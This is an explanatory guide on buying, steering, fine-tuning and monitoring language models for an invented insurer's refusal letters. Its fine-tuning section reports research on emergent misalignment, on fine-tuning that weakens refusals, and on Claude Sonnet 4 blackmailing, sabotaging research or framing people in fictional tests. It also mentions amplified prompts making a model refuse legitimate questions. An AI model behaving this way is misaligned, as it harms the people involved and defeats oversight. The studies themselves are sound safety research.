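The vendor can still change the filters and routing around a fixed snapshot, so the insurer needs the second part of the notice term even if it gets the first. If someone later notices that letters changed in the second week of May, the version record helps them check whether the system changed too.

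Thirty days of overlap is enough if the insurer is prepared. It can run the test battery overnight, and team leaders need about 17 hours each to check the scoring on 200 letters. That leaves roughly three weeks for a pilot. GSA's 15 days for a minor version would leave about one week.

GSA's exit terms are worth copying too. According to Zava, they require the contractor to delete fine-tuned weights, embeddings and caches, including backups, and to document the deletion. Without such terms, a vendor could delete the uploaded letters but keep a model trained on them.

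### What a small buyer can get

A small buyer probably can't negotiate any of this with a large vendor, but can get much of it by choosing the right product.

A deployer can choose an API that offers documented snapshots and save the version name returned with each reply. It can subscribe to the vendor's retirement notices, although vendors differ in how much notice they give and whether they keep to it. If the vendor sells the old and new versions at the same time, the deployer won't need an overlap clause as long as it starts testing as soon as the new one comes out. It can avoid vendors that explicitly ban benchmarking, or email them to ask for an exception. To make it easier to leave, it can pay monthly and keep its prompts, test tasks and logs on its own computers.

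Advance notice of changes to filters, routing or hidden instructions is the hardest term to get. Even the US government has settled for notice after the fact in GSA's clause, and the Energy Department gets advance notice only of changes that affect factuality, neutrality or safety. A small buyer probably can't get a code that reveals every change of settings either, unless the vendor already provides one. It should assume these changes will happen without warning and budget for regular tests.

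If a buyer cares more about keeping a fixed version than having the newest model, it can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The buyer can run the model itself or use a host with content hashes, such as Replicate. Either option gives the buyer more control than any vendor's promise, but the model may write worse letters, and running it takes technical staff.

The invented insurer, with 480 users, has little influence over a company like OpenAI or Google, but a smaller firm that builds its drafting tool may accept most of the terms. That firm can control its own system prompt, logging and testing access, but it can't promise how long the developer will keep the underlying model. The insurer should therefore ask the firm to forward the developer's notices immediately.

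### Acceptance

At acceptance, the buyer confirms that the product does what the contract promised, and often pays for it. This time, the insurer should test the finished product, with its system prompt and filters in place.

Suppose the contract requires at least 80% of letters to explain the clause, and the test gives 84% with a standard error of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 90%, so the true share could be below 80%. The contract should specify whether the measured score or the lower end of the interval has to reach the minimum. Otherwise the two sides can reasonably disagree about whether the requirement was met.

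The contract should also limit the number of times a vendor can attempt the test. A product with a true share of 77% would pass a single test about one time in six if passing depended only on the measured score. With four attempts, each using new tasks, the same product would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once without any improvement.

From this point on, staff need a way to report bad drafts. OMB requires agencies to have one in addition to the vendor's own feedback channel. The insurer could add a button to its drafting tool with choices such as "wrong facts", "missing reason" and "doesn't sound like us". A sudden rise in "missing reason" could be the first sign that the vendor has changed something. These reports are much less useful for detecting value drift, because handlers may gradually come to accept one-sentence reasons. Reports of missing reasons would then fall, and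 the drafts would seem to be improving.

### Renewal

Renewal is the best time to add missing terms, because the insurer can credibly threaten to leave. OMB similarly says that agencies should update existing federal contracts, where practicable, before using an option to extend them.

A few months before the renewal date, the insurer should list every model its tools depend on, including those provided by a reseller, and look up when each will retire. Zava recommends checking that the contract gives the buyer time to test a replacement before the old model retires. The insurer should also check when its testing tools will shut down. For example, OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire one of its Claude models. A company that used that model and had built its tests in that dashboard would have had to replace both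 at once.

The insurer should then rerun the acceptance test with the original minimum scores. Some team leaders may now think that 80% is too strict and that many letters don't need an explanation of the clause. They could be right, since two years of customer responses may have shown that shorter letters work well. But they could also think this because the model's letters have gradually changed their standards. Before the insurer lowers a minimum score, someone should write down the reason and check it against the letters and comments in the frozen archive. Because the original score is in the contract, the insurer has to decide whether to relax its standard, which might otherwise have happened unnoticed.

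## Changing the defaults with a system prompt

Suppose the model the insurer bought writes refusal letters that average 110 words, while its handlers' old letters average 142. In the test battery, the model also explained the policy clause only 62% of the time, compared with 88% for the handlers. A system prompt is the easiest way to close these gaps. Writing one may take an afternoon, but checking it takes longer, because its effect can fade by the twentieth letter, and fixing one feature of the letters can make another worse.

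### How a system prompt acts on a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token based on all the text so far, and a higher score makes a token more likely. The system prompt is part of that text, so it shifts the scores, but the model's weights still raise the scores of tokens that fit the style the vendor trained.

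Suppose the model has written "We cannot pay for your kitchen", and the next token can only be "because" or a full stop.

| | Score of "because" | Score of the full stop | Chance of "because" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default prompt | 1.0 | 2.5 | 18% |
| House prompt | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| House prompt, amplified | 3.0 | 2.5 | 62% |

The house prompt doubles the chance of an explanation, but most letters still won't have one. In this sense, training can outweigh a prompt even when the model has processed the prompt correctly.

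The last row uses a method from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. They run the model with the custom prompt and again with a default one, then amplify the difference:

amplified score = custom score + α × (custom score − default score)

The paper reports that setting α to 1, as in the table, improved adherence to instructions on matters such as length and format by an average of 5.2 percentage points. But the gains in its main results table average only 3.1 points, and more than half of the total comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 8.5. Raising α to 2 made four of the five models less accurate than without amplification. The method needs the model's full scores, so the researchers used open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most deployers that rent a commercial model can't use the method.

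### Surface features and priorities

Instructions about surface features such as length, format and greeting usually apply to every letter and don't conflict with the model's training. Priorities are harder to set with an instruction, because they apply only in some cases. The insurer may want the model to explain the clause even when the handler is in a hurry, or to refer a doubtful claim to a person instead of drafting a refusal. The model then has to recognize the situation and perhaps withhold help that its training rewarded.

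Dong and colleagues show how strong that training can be. They told five models to act as specialists, such as a medical assistant, and to refuse questions on other subjects. With an ordinary system prompt, the models refused only 18% to 66% of the off-topic questions. One model, told to imitate a student who is bad at math, still solved 91% of the problems. Models could also fail to follow an instruction to refer doubtful claims to a colleague.

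Newer and larger models seem easier to steer. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models dilemmas that set one value against another, such as a surveillance plan that trades freedom for security. The models answered once from a neutral position, once in a role that favored the value being tested and once in a role that opposed it. The answers followed the expected order for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, including all ten values for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. In a second test, on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, naming and defining a value made it the model's top priority every time.

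These are the best results available on recent leading models, though GPT-5.6 Sol predates the GPT-6 models. They probably overstate what a house prompt can do. The prompt in the second test told the model to be "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", which would make it unsuitable for writing insurance letters. Each dilemma also required only one reply, and arguing for a value is still helpful, while handing a case to someone else may not be.

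A gentler instruction had a smaller effect in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit. Prompting them to emphasize empathy and understanding raised their use of that value by 20% to 40%, but differences between the models persisted. When the researchers told the models to value agreement as much as being correct, all three changed their verdicts more often, but GPT-4.1 still changed its verdicts least often. The researchers call these models outdated, but if the pattern still holds, a good system prompt won't make two vendors' models interchangeable, and the insurer should compare them again with the prompt in place.

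### A steering test

A steering test measures how far a prompt moves the model and whether the effect lasts. It reuses the test battery:

1. Run the tasks with no system prompt.
2. Run them with the house prompt.
3. Run them with its opposite, such as an instruction to keep letters as short as possible and give the reason in one sentence.
4. Repeat all three runs late in a long conversation, for example at turn 20, where a turn is one message and its reply.
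5. Score every indicator, including those that the prompt doesn't mention.

The invented insurer's house prompt asks for letters of about 140 words that explain the clause. It gets these results:

| Indicator | Handlers | No prompt | Opposite prompt | House prompt, turn 1 | House prompt, turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per letter | 142 | 110 | 86 | 138 | 121 |
| Explains the clause | 88% | 62% | 30% | 84% | 73% |
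| Says what evidence could change a doubtful decision (not in the prompt) | 45% | 38% | 20% | 24% | 29% |

The most useful number is the share of the gap that the prompt closes:

share closed = (prompted − default) ÷ (house norm − default)

For length, the gap is 142 − 110 = 32 words. The system prompt reduces this gap by 28 words (88%) at turn 1 but by only 11 words (34%) at turn 20, so an insurer that tested only first replies would think it had solved the problem.

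This calculation assumes that letters written without the system prompt still average 110 words at turn 20. If they had shrunk to 104, the system prompt would close 17 words of a 38-word gap, or 45%. Part of the decline would then come from the model's default getting shorter during the conversation, so the run without a system prompt also needs to continue to turn 20.

Comparing the house prompt with its opposite shows how much the model responds to instructions about a feature. Here the range between the two prompts is 138 − 86 = 52 words at turn 1. If the opposite prompt produces 100 words at turn 20, the range has shrunk to 21. When the house prompt gives a poor result, better wording might help if the range is wide, but is less likely to be enough if the range is close to zero. In Zhang and colleagues' dilemmas, the equivalent range averaged 2.46 points on a scale from 1 to 6, but it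 was about twice as wide for power (3.20) as for security (1.58). The insurer should therefore measure the range separately for each indicator.

Testing a model's priorities requires matched pairs of tasks, one where the model should act and one where it shouldn't. Suppose a prompt makes the model refer 80% of doubtful claims to a person, but also 60% of routine ones. The prompt has mostly made the model refer more claims, and the model still distinguishes poorly between doubtful and routine ones. Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they amplified the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. The model refused 61% of off-topic questions, up from 18%, but it accepted only 73% of the questions it was supposed to answer, down from 99%.

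### Changes that nobody asked for

In the invented results, the house prompt made letters longer, but fewer of them told the customer what evidence could change the decision. Side effects like this are common. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1. They distinguished the error of missing the requested change from that of changing something else.

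Suppose the insurer wants letters that are 0.4 easier to read. The new letters are 0.3 easier to read but also 0.4 less formal. The model has undershot the target by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25%. The letters have moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, where 0 would mean no unrequested change.

The best model's median side-effect score was about 0.72. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested change but had almost as many side effects. Neither more detailed prompts nor an instruction to leave everything else alone solved the problem. Models also did worse on requests for unusual combinations, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. An insurer that wants simple but formal letters is making this kind of request. The study tested single rewrites by models no newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so current models may do better.

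Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in models from 2026. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gave eight models, including Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2, a persona to play. In all eight, the persona also changed traits that the prompt hadn't mentioned, and still did so at turn 10. Stating what the persona covered, and what the model should do otherwise, reduced this leakage in every model. But only three models stayed below the researchers' leakage threshold of 0.05 throughout. Four others scored between 0.18 and 0.43 at the first measurement, compared with 0.70 to 0.93 for the original prompt. A house prompt should therefore state its scope, for example that the length rule applies only to refusal letters, but the insurer still has to check the other indicators. Even a plain length rule can do damage, as when a word limit in one of Anthropic's system prompts lowered coding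 scores.

### Why prompts fade in long conversations

A handler who drafts letters in the same chat all morning may reach turn 20. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) replayed 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each. One system prompt asked for a cold, impersonal style and another for sarcasm. They used 7-point scales to measure how far the replies were from the same model's replies without either prompt.

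| Model | Cold style, early → late | Sarcastic style, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 → 1.96 | 2.78 → 1.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.61 → 2.12 | 2.84 → 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 → 2.51 | 3.80 → 3.65 |

The cold style faded but kept 72% to 85% of its initial distance. Sarcasm mostly disappeared in two models and barely faded in the third. The cold style faded about twice as much in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment, which is a problem for an insurer that wants to avoid effusive sympathy. But all three models are old, and the software dropped earlier messages as the conversations grew, which may have contributed to the fading.

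*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested models on concrete instructions, such as avoiding pronouns, in 50-turn conversations. Adherence to a single instruction fell by 26% on average. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by no more than 12%, which suggests that adherence declines less in stronger models. With three instructions from the start, the average drop was 38%, and a deployer's system prompt will probably contain more than three. However, these instructions came from the user, and a model may follow a system prompt more consistently.

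The usual explanation for why a system prompt loses influence over a long conversation is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next token. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes how the system prompt gets a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. An experiment in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) supports this. A very small model was instructed to answer only in French, and it stayed in French throughout 31% of its long replies. When the researchers directed extra attention to the system prompt, the figure rose to 94%.

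Forgetting can't fully explain the decline, though. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o still had all 12 tracked facts right after 140 turns. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), which tests separately whether models can restate a constraint and whether they obey it, also questions whether forgetting is the cause. Asking the model at turn 20 whether it remembers the house style is therefore a poor test, because it may recite the rules correctly and then break them by writing a 121-word letter.

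The model also tends to continue in the style of its own earlier replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which tests models in spoken conversations, found that they followed early instructions as well or better in longer dialogues. It had filled the history with replies that obeyed the instructions, and it suggests that the models imitated them. This could work against the insurer, since a few short letters early in a chat may lead to more. *Memory Inception* (2026) uses this tendency as a stress test by filling the history with text in the opposite style before the task begins. The insurer could do the same with 19 curt letters and see what the model writes at turn 20.

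The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every letter, which the drafting tool can do automatically. If handlers need a long conversation, the tool can repeat a short reminder. Canaverde and colleagues found that when a new instruction replaced an old one, adherence returned to its first-turn level but then fell faster than before.

### When the prompt drops out, and editing the weights instead

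A prompt can also stop working all at once. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and software that makes room by deleting the oldest text may delete the system prompt first. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, tested this with Llama-3-8B and a window of 8,192 tokens. The model kept to a style such as pessimism until about turn 36, when the prompt fell out of the window and adherence dropped to zero. Repeating the prompt at every turn prevented this, but the repetitions took up 40% of the window, so it was full by turn 23.

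Their alternative is to edit the model's weights. They ran 10,000 requests with and without a style prompt and recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. The average difference between the two runs gives a direction, r, that represents the style. They then changed the weights W that write into this activity:

new W = W + α × r × rᵀ × W

The added term strengthens whatever part of the output already points in the direction of the style. No style prompt is needed afterward, so there is none to drop out of the context window. Adherence to the style stayed above 98% throughout the long conversations.

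While the prompt was still in the context window, it worked slightly better than the edit. Across eight styles, including "concise" and "verbose", 99% of prompted replies and 95% of replies from the edited model had the right style. The prompted replies also scored higher for quality, at 7.62 out of 10 against 7.13. The edit's results depended heavily on its strength, α. Adherence was 45% when α was 1.0 and 95% at the best settings, which were mostly between 1.1 and 1.4. The edit also failed to produce detailed roles, such as a botanist who specializes in subtropical orchids. An edit might make every letter longer, but it probably couldn't teach the model when to refer a claim.

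The collapse at turn 36 is weak evidence of how well current models follow prompts. Their context windows are usually many times larger, and well-designed software keeps the system prompt and deletes old messages. The insurer should ask whoever built its drafting tool what gets deleted when a conversation is too long. In a steering test, a sudden drop to the default suggests that the prompt is missing, while a gradual decline suggests that it is still present but losing influence.

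### Why "fair" and "careful" steer poorly

A model told to "be careful" will probably follow the most common meaning of that phrase in its training, which may be to add more disclaimers, when the insurer wanted it to check the plumber's report against the customer's account. Dong and colleagues make a similar point about "act like a child", a short phrase that stands for many rules the writer hasn't listed. Vague instructions are also hard to test. Canaverde and colleagues removed requests such as "Write a creative response" from their benchmark because AI judges can disagree about whether a reply has complied with them.

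The definitions behind the insurer's indicators can replace most vague words:

| Vague instruction | Instruction the model can follow and a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Be careful | If the customer's account and the plumber's report disagree, do not draft a refusal. List the disagreements and tell the handler to refer the claim. |
| Be fair | Apply the same clause to the same cause of damage. If this claim differs from the usual case, state the difference. |
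| Be caring | Mention the room, the cause of the leak and anything the customer asked about. |

The wording of instructions can affect how well a model follows them, even when the content stays the same. Dong and colleagues wrote one set of instructions in five ways, and Qwen-2.5-7B's adherence ranged from 57% for ordinary sentences to 64% for a list. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but trying two or three versions takes little effort.

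Several concrete statements also steer a model better than one. In another of their tests, a system prompt described a persona through statements that such a person might make. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five models' steerability was between 0.60 and 0.83 with one statement and between 0.85 and 0.93 with five. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a few of its best old letters, which should cover different kinds of claims and show the model what an adequate explanation looks like. If the prompt has only one example, the model may copy phrases from it into every letter, so the insurer should check its templating indicators after adding any examples.

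### Other people's instructions

The house prompt is only one of several sets of instructions, which different parties along the supply chain can issue with different levels of authority (*Prompt Governance?*, 2026). In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) write that the vendor's core rules usually come first, then the deployer's prompt, then the user's requests and settings. If the vendor requires a disclaimer on legal matters, the house prompt may not be able to remove it.

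The vendor can also edit its prompts quickly. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in one week of July 2025, adding and removing a line that allowed politically incorrect answers. If the insurer's staff work in a vendor's chat product, an edit like this could change their letters even if the house prompt and the model stay the same.

Handlers can override the house prompt too, by choosing a "concise" setting in the product or typing "just one line, please". In theory the house prompt has priority, but the model may treat it as a general preference and the handler's request as an exception. The house prompt should therefore specify what handlers can change. For example, it could let them choose the length and tone as long as every refusal explains the clause. The steering test should include requests like these and the settings that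 staff actually use.

It is also useful for the insurer to count such requests, if its privacy rules allow it. Suppose handlers ask for a shorter letter in 5% of requests in the first month and 30% a year later, with the same model, prompt and mix of claims. The house prompt may still be working as intended, but the handlers now want something different from what it was written to protect.

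## Changing the defaults by fine-tuning

The invented insurer's house prompt left two problems. Its effect on length weakened by turn 20, and fewer letters on doubtful claims told the customer what evidence could change the decision. Fine-tuning might solve both because it changes the model's weights rather than relying on an instruction whose effect can weaken. But the insurer has to supply good examples, check that the training hasn't damaged other behavior, and repeat the work whenever it loses access to the base model (the model it started from).

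### How supervised fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Microsoft suggests starting with this method for most projects, including those about style and tone. For the insurer, each input is a claims file with a handler's request, and each output is a letter that a good handler sent. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model processes the file and the letter up to some point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
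2. The training software compares these probabilities with the token the handler actually wrote and calculates an error, called the loss.
3. The software works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss.
4. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

The loss for one token is:

loss = −ln(probability of the handler's token)

After writing "We cannot pay for your kitchen", the model gave "because" an 18% chance of coming next. If the handler's letter continues with "because", the loss is −ln(0.18) = 1.7. After training on many such letters, the chance might rise to 60% and the loss fall to 0.5. The model would then explain more refusals without being told to.

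Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computing power. A low-rank adapter, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

new W = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Xu and Sheng's edit for chat style also makes a low-rank change to the weights, but calculates it from one direction instead of learning it from examples. With an open-weight model, the insurer can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it off to restore the original model.

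### What a deployer can fine-tune today

In May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that hadn't used it before, and existing customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI had promoted fine-tuning a year earlier as a way to teach a model an industry's "terminology, style, and context". Tessl attributes the change to better models needing less fine-tuning.

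Microsoft's Foundry service still offers some of OpenAI's older models. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to allow training of GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and use of the tuned versions until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down the same base model. Microsoft also offered fine-tuning of four open-weight models in public preview, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

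Google offers fine-tuning for newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a summary of Google's documentation. Google Cloud excludes this tuning from its service guarantees. It says that tuned models learn to omit their thinking step, and Kaplan found that reasoning can hide a shift caused by fine-tuning. The insurer should therefore compare models with reasoning both on and off where it can. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also covers several open-weight models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GLM 4.7 Flash.

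Amazon's customers could once fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but Amazon no longer offers the model. A company can fine-tune any open-weight model whose license allows it, using its own or rented hardware.

### Preparing the letters

The insurer might start with 1,500 letters that were written before it used AI and that team leaders judged good. The letters should come from many handlers, or the model may pick up one person's habits. The insurer should remove letters containing a refusal that was later overturned on appeal, and those that cite outdated clauses or deadlines.

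The insurer should also include claims where the right response wasn't a refusal, such as those where a handler asked for more evidence or referred the claim to a colleague. If every training example ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse claims regardless of what the file contains.

Each training input has to contain the facts its letter uses. Suppose a handler wrote "as you told me on the phone", but the file has no record of the call. Training on that pair rewards the model for inventing phone calls. Someone should add the missing note or drop the letter from the training data.

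Models can memorize parts of their training data, so the insurer should replace names, addresses and policy numbers with invented ones, and remove any mention of illnesses or debts that didn't affect the decision. It shouldn't have a model rewrite the whole letter to make these changes, because that could bring the vendor's style back into the examples.

Finally, the insurer splits the claims into groups. It might use 1,200 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for a final test. All letters about one claim belong in the same group, and no claim in the test battery can be in the training group. Training should stop when the loss on the validation letters no longer falls, because after that the model is mostly memorizing the training letters.

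### Comparing the tuned model with the prompted one

The insurer then runs the same battery on the untouched model, the prompted model and the tuned model. The tuned model's results below are invented, like the others.

| Indicator | Handlers | Untouched | Prompted | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per letter, turn 1 | 142 | 110 | 138 | 140 |
| Words per letter, turn 20 | – | 110 | 121 | 136 |
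| Explains the clause | 88% | 62% | 84% | 86% |
| Says what evidence could change a doubtful decision | 45% | 38% | 24% | 43% |
| Declines a handler's request to leave out the appeal route | – | 95% | 95% | 80% |

The tuned model is hardly better than the prompted one at explaining the clause. The 2-point difference is well below the roughly 9 points that 40 tasks can reliably detect. The tuned model does much better on doubtful claims, probably because the old letters contained a sentence about further evidence that nobody had thought to put in the prompt. But it is also more likely to hide the appeal route, and an insurer that tested only ordinary letters would have missed this.

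### How an archive can bring back old faults

A model trained on old letters can also learn their faults. Suppose handlers explained the clause in 95% of refusals to customers who wrote fluent English but in only 75% of refusals to those who didn't, and team leaders never noticed because they read one letter at a time. A model could learn this difference even after the insurer had removed every name, because the input includes the customer's own account, which shows how fluently they write.

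To check, the insurer can give the tuned model pairs of files that differ only in the customer's name, district or fluency. If the model explains the clause much more often for one version, it is treating customers unequally. The insurer should also test the original model on the same pairs, since it may already be biased.

Deleting the worst letters may not solve the problem. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering bad examples out of fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly at Google DeepMind. The paper studied traits such as confusion about dates, which Gemini had picked up largely from the model that wrote its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples didn't remove the trait, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. People wrote the insurer's letters, so the result may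 not carry over. Still, it suggests that the insurer should rewrite the letters with thin explanations instead of only deleting them, and then repeat the paired test.

### Side effects on unrelated behavior

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's character.

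Even a small adapter can have a large effect on a model's behavior. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause misalignment. The misalignment may be easy to reverse, though. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its behavior.

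Most refusal letters are nothing like deliberately insecure code, but an archive may include some that mislead customers, for example by implying that they can't appeal. The insurer should be most careful to find and replace these.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples has also weakened a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2024) reports that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, an ordinary public collection of instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful requests it answered from almost zero to about 16%. Adding examples of refusals reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it. The model is now several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The likely cause still applies to the insurer, because in nearly all of its examples somebody asks for a letter and gets one.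 It should add cases where the right reply is to decline, such as a request to omit the appeal route.

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents developed training methods that significantly reduced ten problems, including deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and the models largely kept their general abilities. But the agents could measure each problem and try many methods, which gave them feedback that a deployer lacks when it trains once on its old letters.

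### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

If the insurer trains a model to be candid in letters refusing water damage claims, it would like the model to be candid in settlement offers and replies to complaints too. The best evidence on whether training carries over in this way comes from developers who try to train values into their own models.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

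Training on scenarios like those in the test still didn't improve the model's results in a separate, broader audit. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked better. Its 3 million tokens matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

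Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), the head of another project at the same company, sounded less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best after many attempts, some of which failed in the way Lindsey describes. A deployer's first attempt will probably be closer to those failures.

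The result may also depend on training that the deployer never sees. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. Fine-tuning on the insurer's letters could therefore affect Gemini and Llama differently.

The insurer can test for this by leaving one kind of letter out of the training set. If it trains on water damage and theft, it can check whether the model is also more candid about storm damage. It could also train on handlers' notes about why a claim needed a fuller explanation. Kutasov and colleagues' results make that worth trying, though nobody seems to have shown that it works for letters.

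### Retraining, or running open weights

A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the new base for customers whose fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models would shut down in October 2026. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano to shut down in April 2027. By then, nobody will be able to start a new training job on the self-serve platform. A customer who followed the recommendation would have to move again within six months.

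The training is cheap. Each run in Chen and colleagues' study took about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, although larger models take longer. Most of the cost is staff time spent updating the examples, checking the scores and running a new pilot. If that takes 150 hours at $60 an hour, each forced move costs $9,000 in staff time.

With open weights, the insurer decides when the model changes. At an assumed $3 an hour, one rented processor running all year costs $26,280 (8,760 hours × $3). Four hours of maintenance a week at $80 an hour adds $16,640, for a total of about $43,000. On these figures, using the vendor's model would cost as much, excluding usage fees, only if the vendor forced almost five moves a year. Open weights are therefore unlikely to save money for a company of this size.

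Fixed weights make drift easier to investigate. If the letters change while the model stays the same, the insurer can rule out a change by the vendor and look at its own staff, prompt and mix of claims. For this to work, it also has to keep track of the adapter, system prompt, sampling settings, numerical precision and the software that runs the model, and hold them fixed, because each can affect the replies. The insurer should record a checksum of the files and rerun its tests after any change to the server. Staying on a fixed model also means giving up the improvements in newer ones.

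The insurer should be careful about adding recent letters whenever it retrains the model. Many of them will have started as the model's drafts, so training on them could reinforce its habits as if they were the house style. Letters from before the rollout, or ones that staff wrote unaided, are safer.

### When fine-tuning is worth it

A prompt is easier to correct than a fine-tuned model, and the insurer can move it to another vendor in an afternoon. Fine-tuning makes more sense when a well-tested prompt still leaves a large gap, when the company sends thousands of similar letters, and when experienced staff agree on which past letters are good. If they disagree, the fine-tuned model will imitate whichever kind of letter is most common in the training data.

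The invented insurer should probably wait to fine-tune. Starting a new conversation for each letter would prevent most of the fading, and one more line in the prompt might bring back the sentence about further evidence. If that line makes the letters worse in some other way, and rewriting it several times doesn't help, the insurer will have a good reason to fine-tune.

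## Noticing when the vendor changes the model

The invented insurer now uses the vendor's model with a house prompt and no fine-tuning, so its letters depend on a system that the vendor can change at any time. If the letters get shorter next spring, the insurer will need to know whether the model changed or its own handlers did. It can tell only if it has been measuring the model regularly.

### What can change under one name

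A model's replies depend on much more than its weights. Abraham and Bucknall list many other parts that a vendor can change while the name stays the same. Six kinds of change matter most for the insurer's letters:

| What can change | Possible effect on a refusal letter | Does a snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A different length, tone or structure | Yes, if the vendor keeps its promise |
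| The vendor's own system prompt | A new word limit or disclaimer | No |
| Default reasoning effort | Less checking of the file before the model writes | No, but software that uses the API can often set the effort itself |
| Safety filters | A blocked letter about an injury | No |
| Routing | Some letters come from another model or a faulty server | No |
| Serving hardware and software, including numerical precision | Slightly different wording, occasionally errors | No |

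*Auditing a Moving Target* reports that vendors confirm such changes in their own documents. OpenAI states that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year, which can alter the output even when the model stays the same. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

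Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

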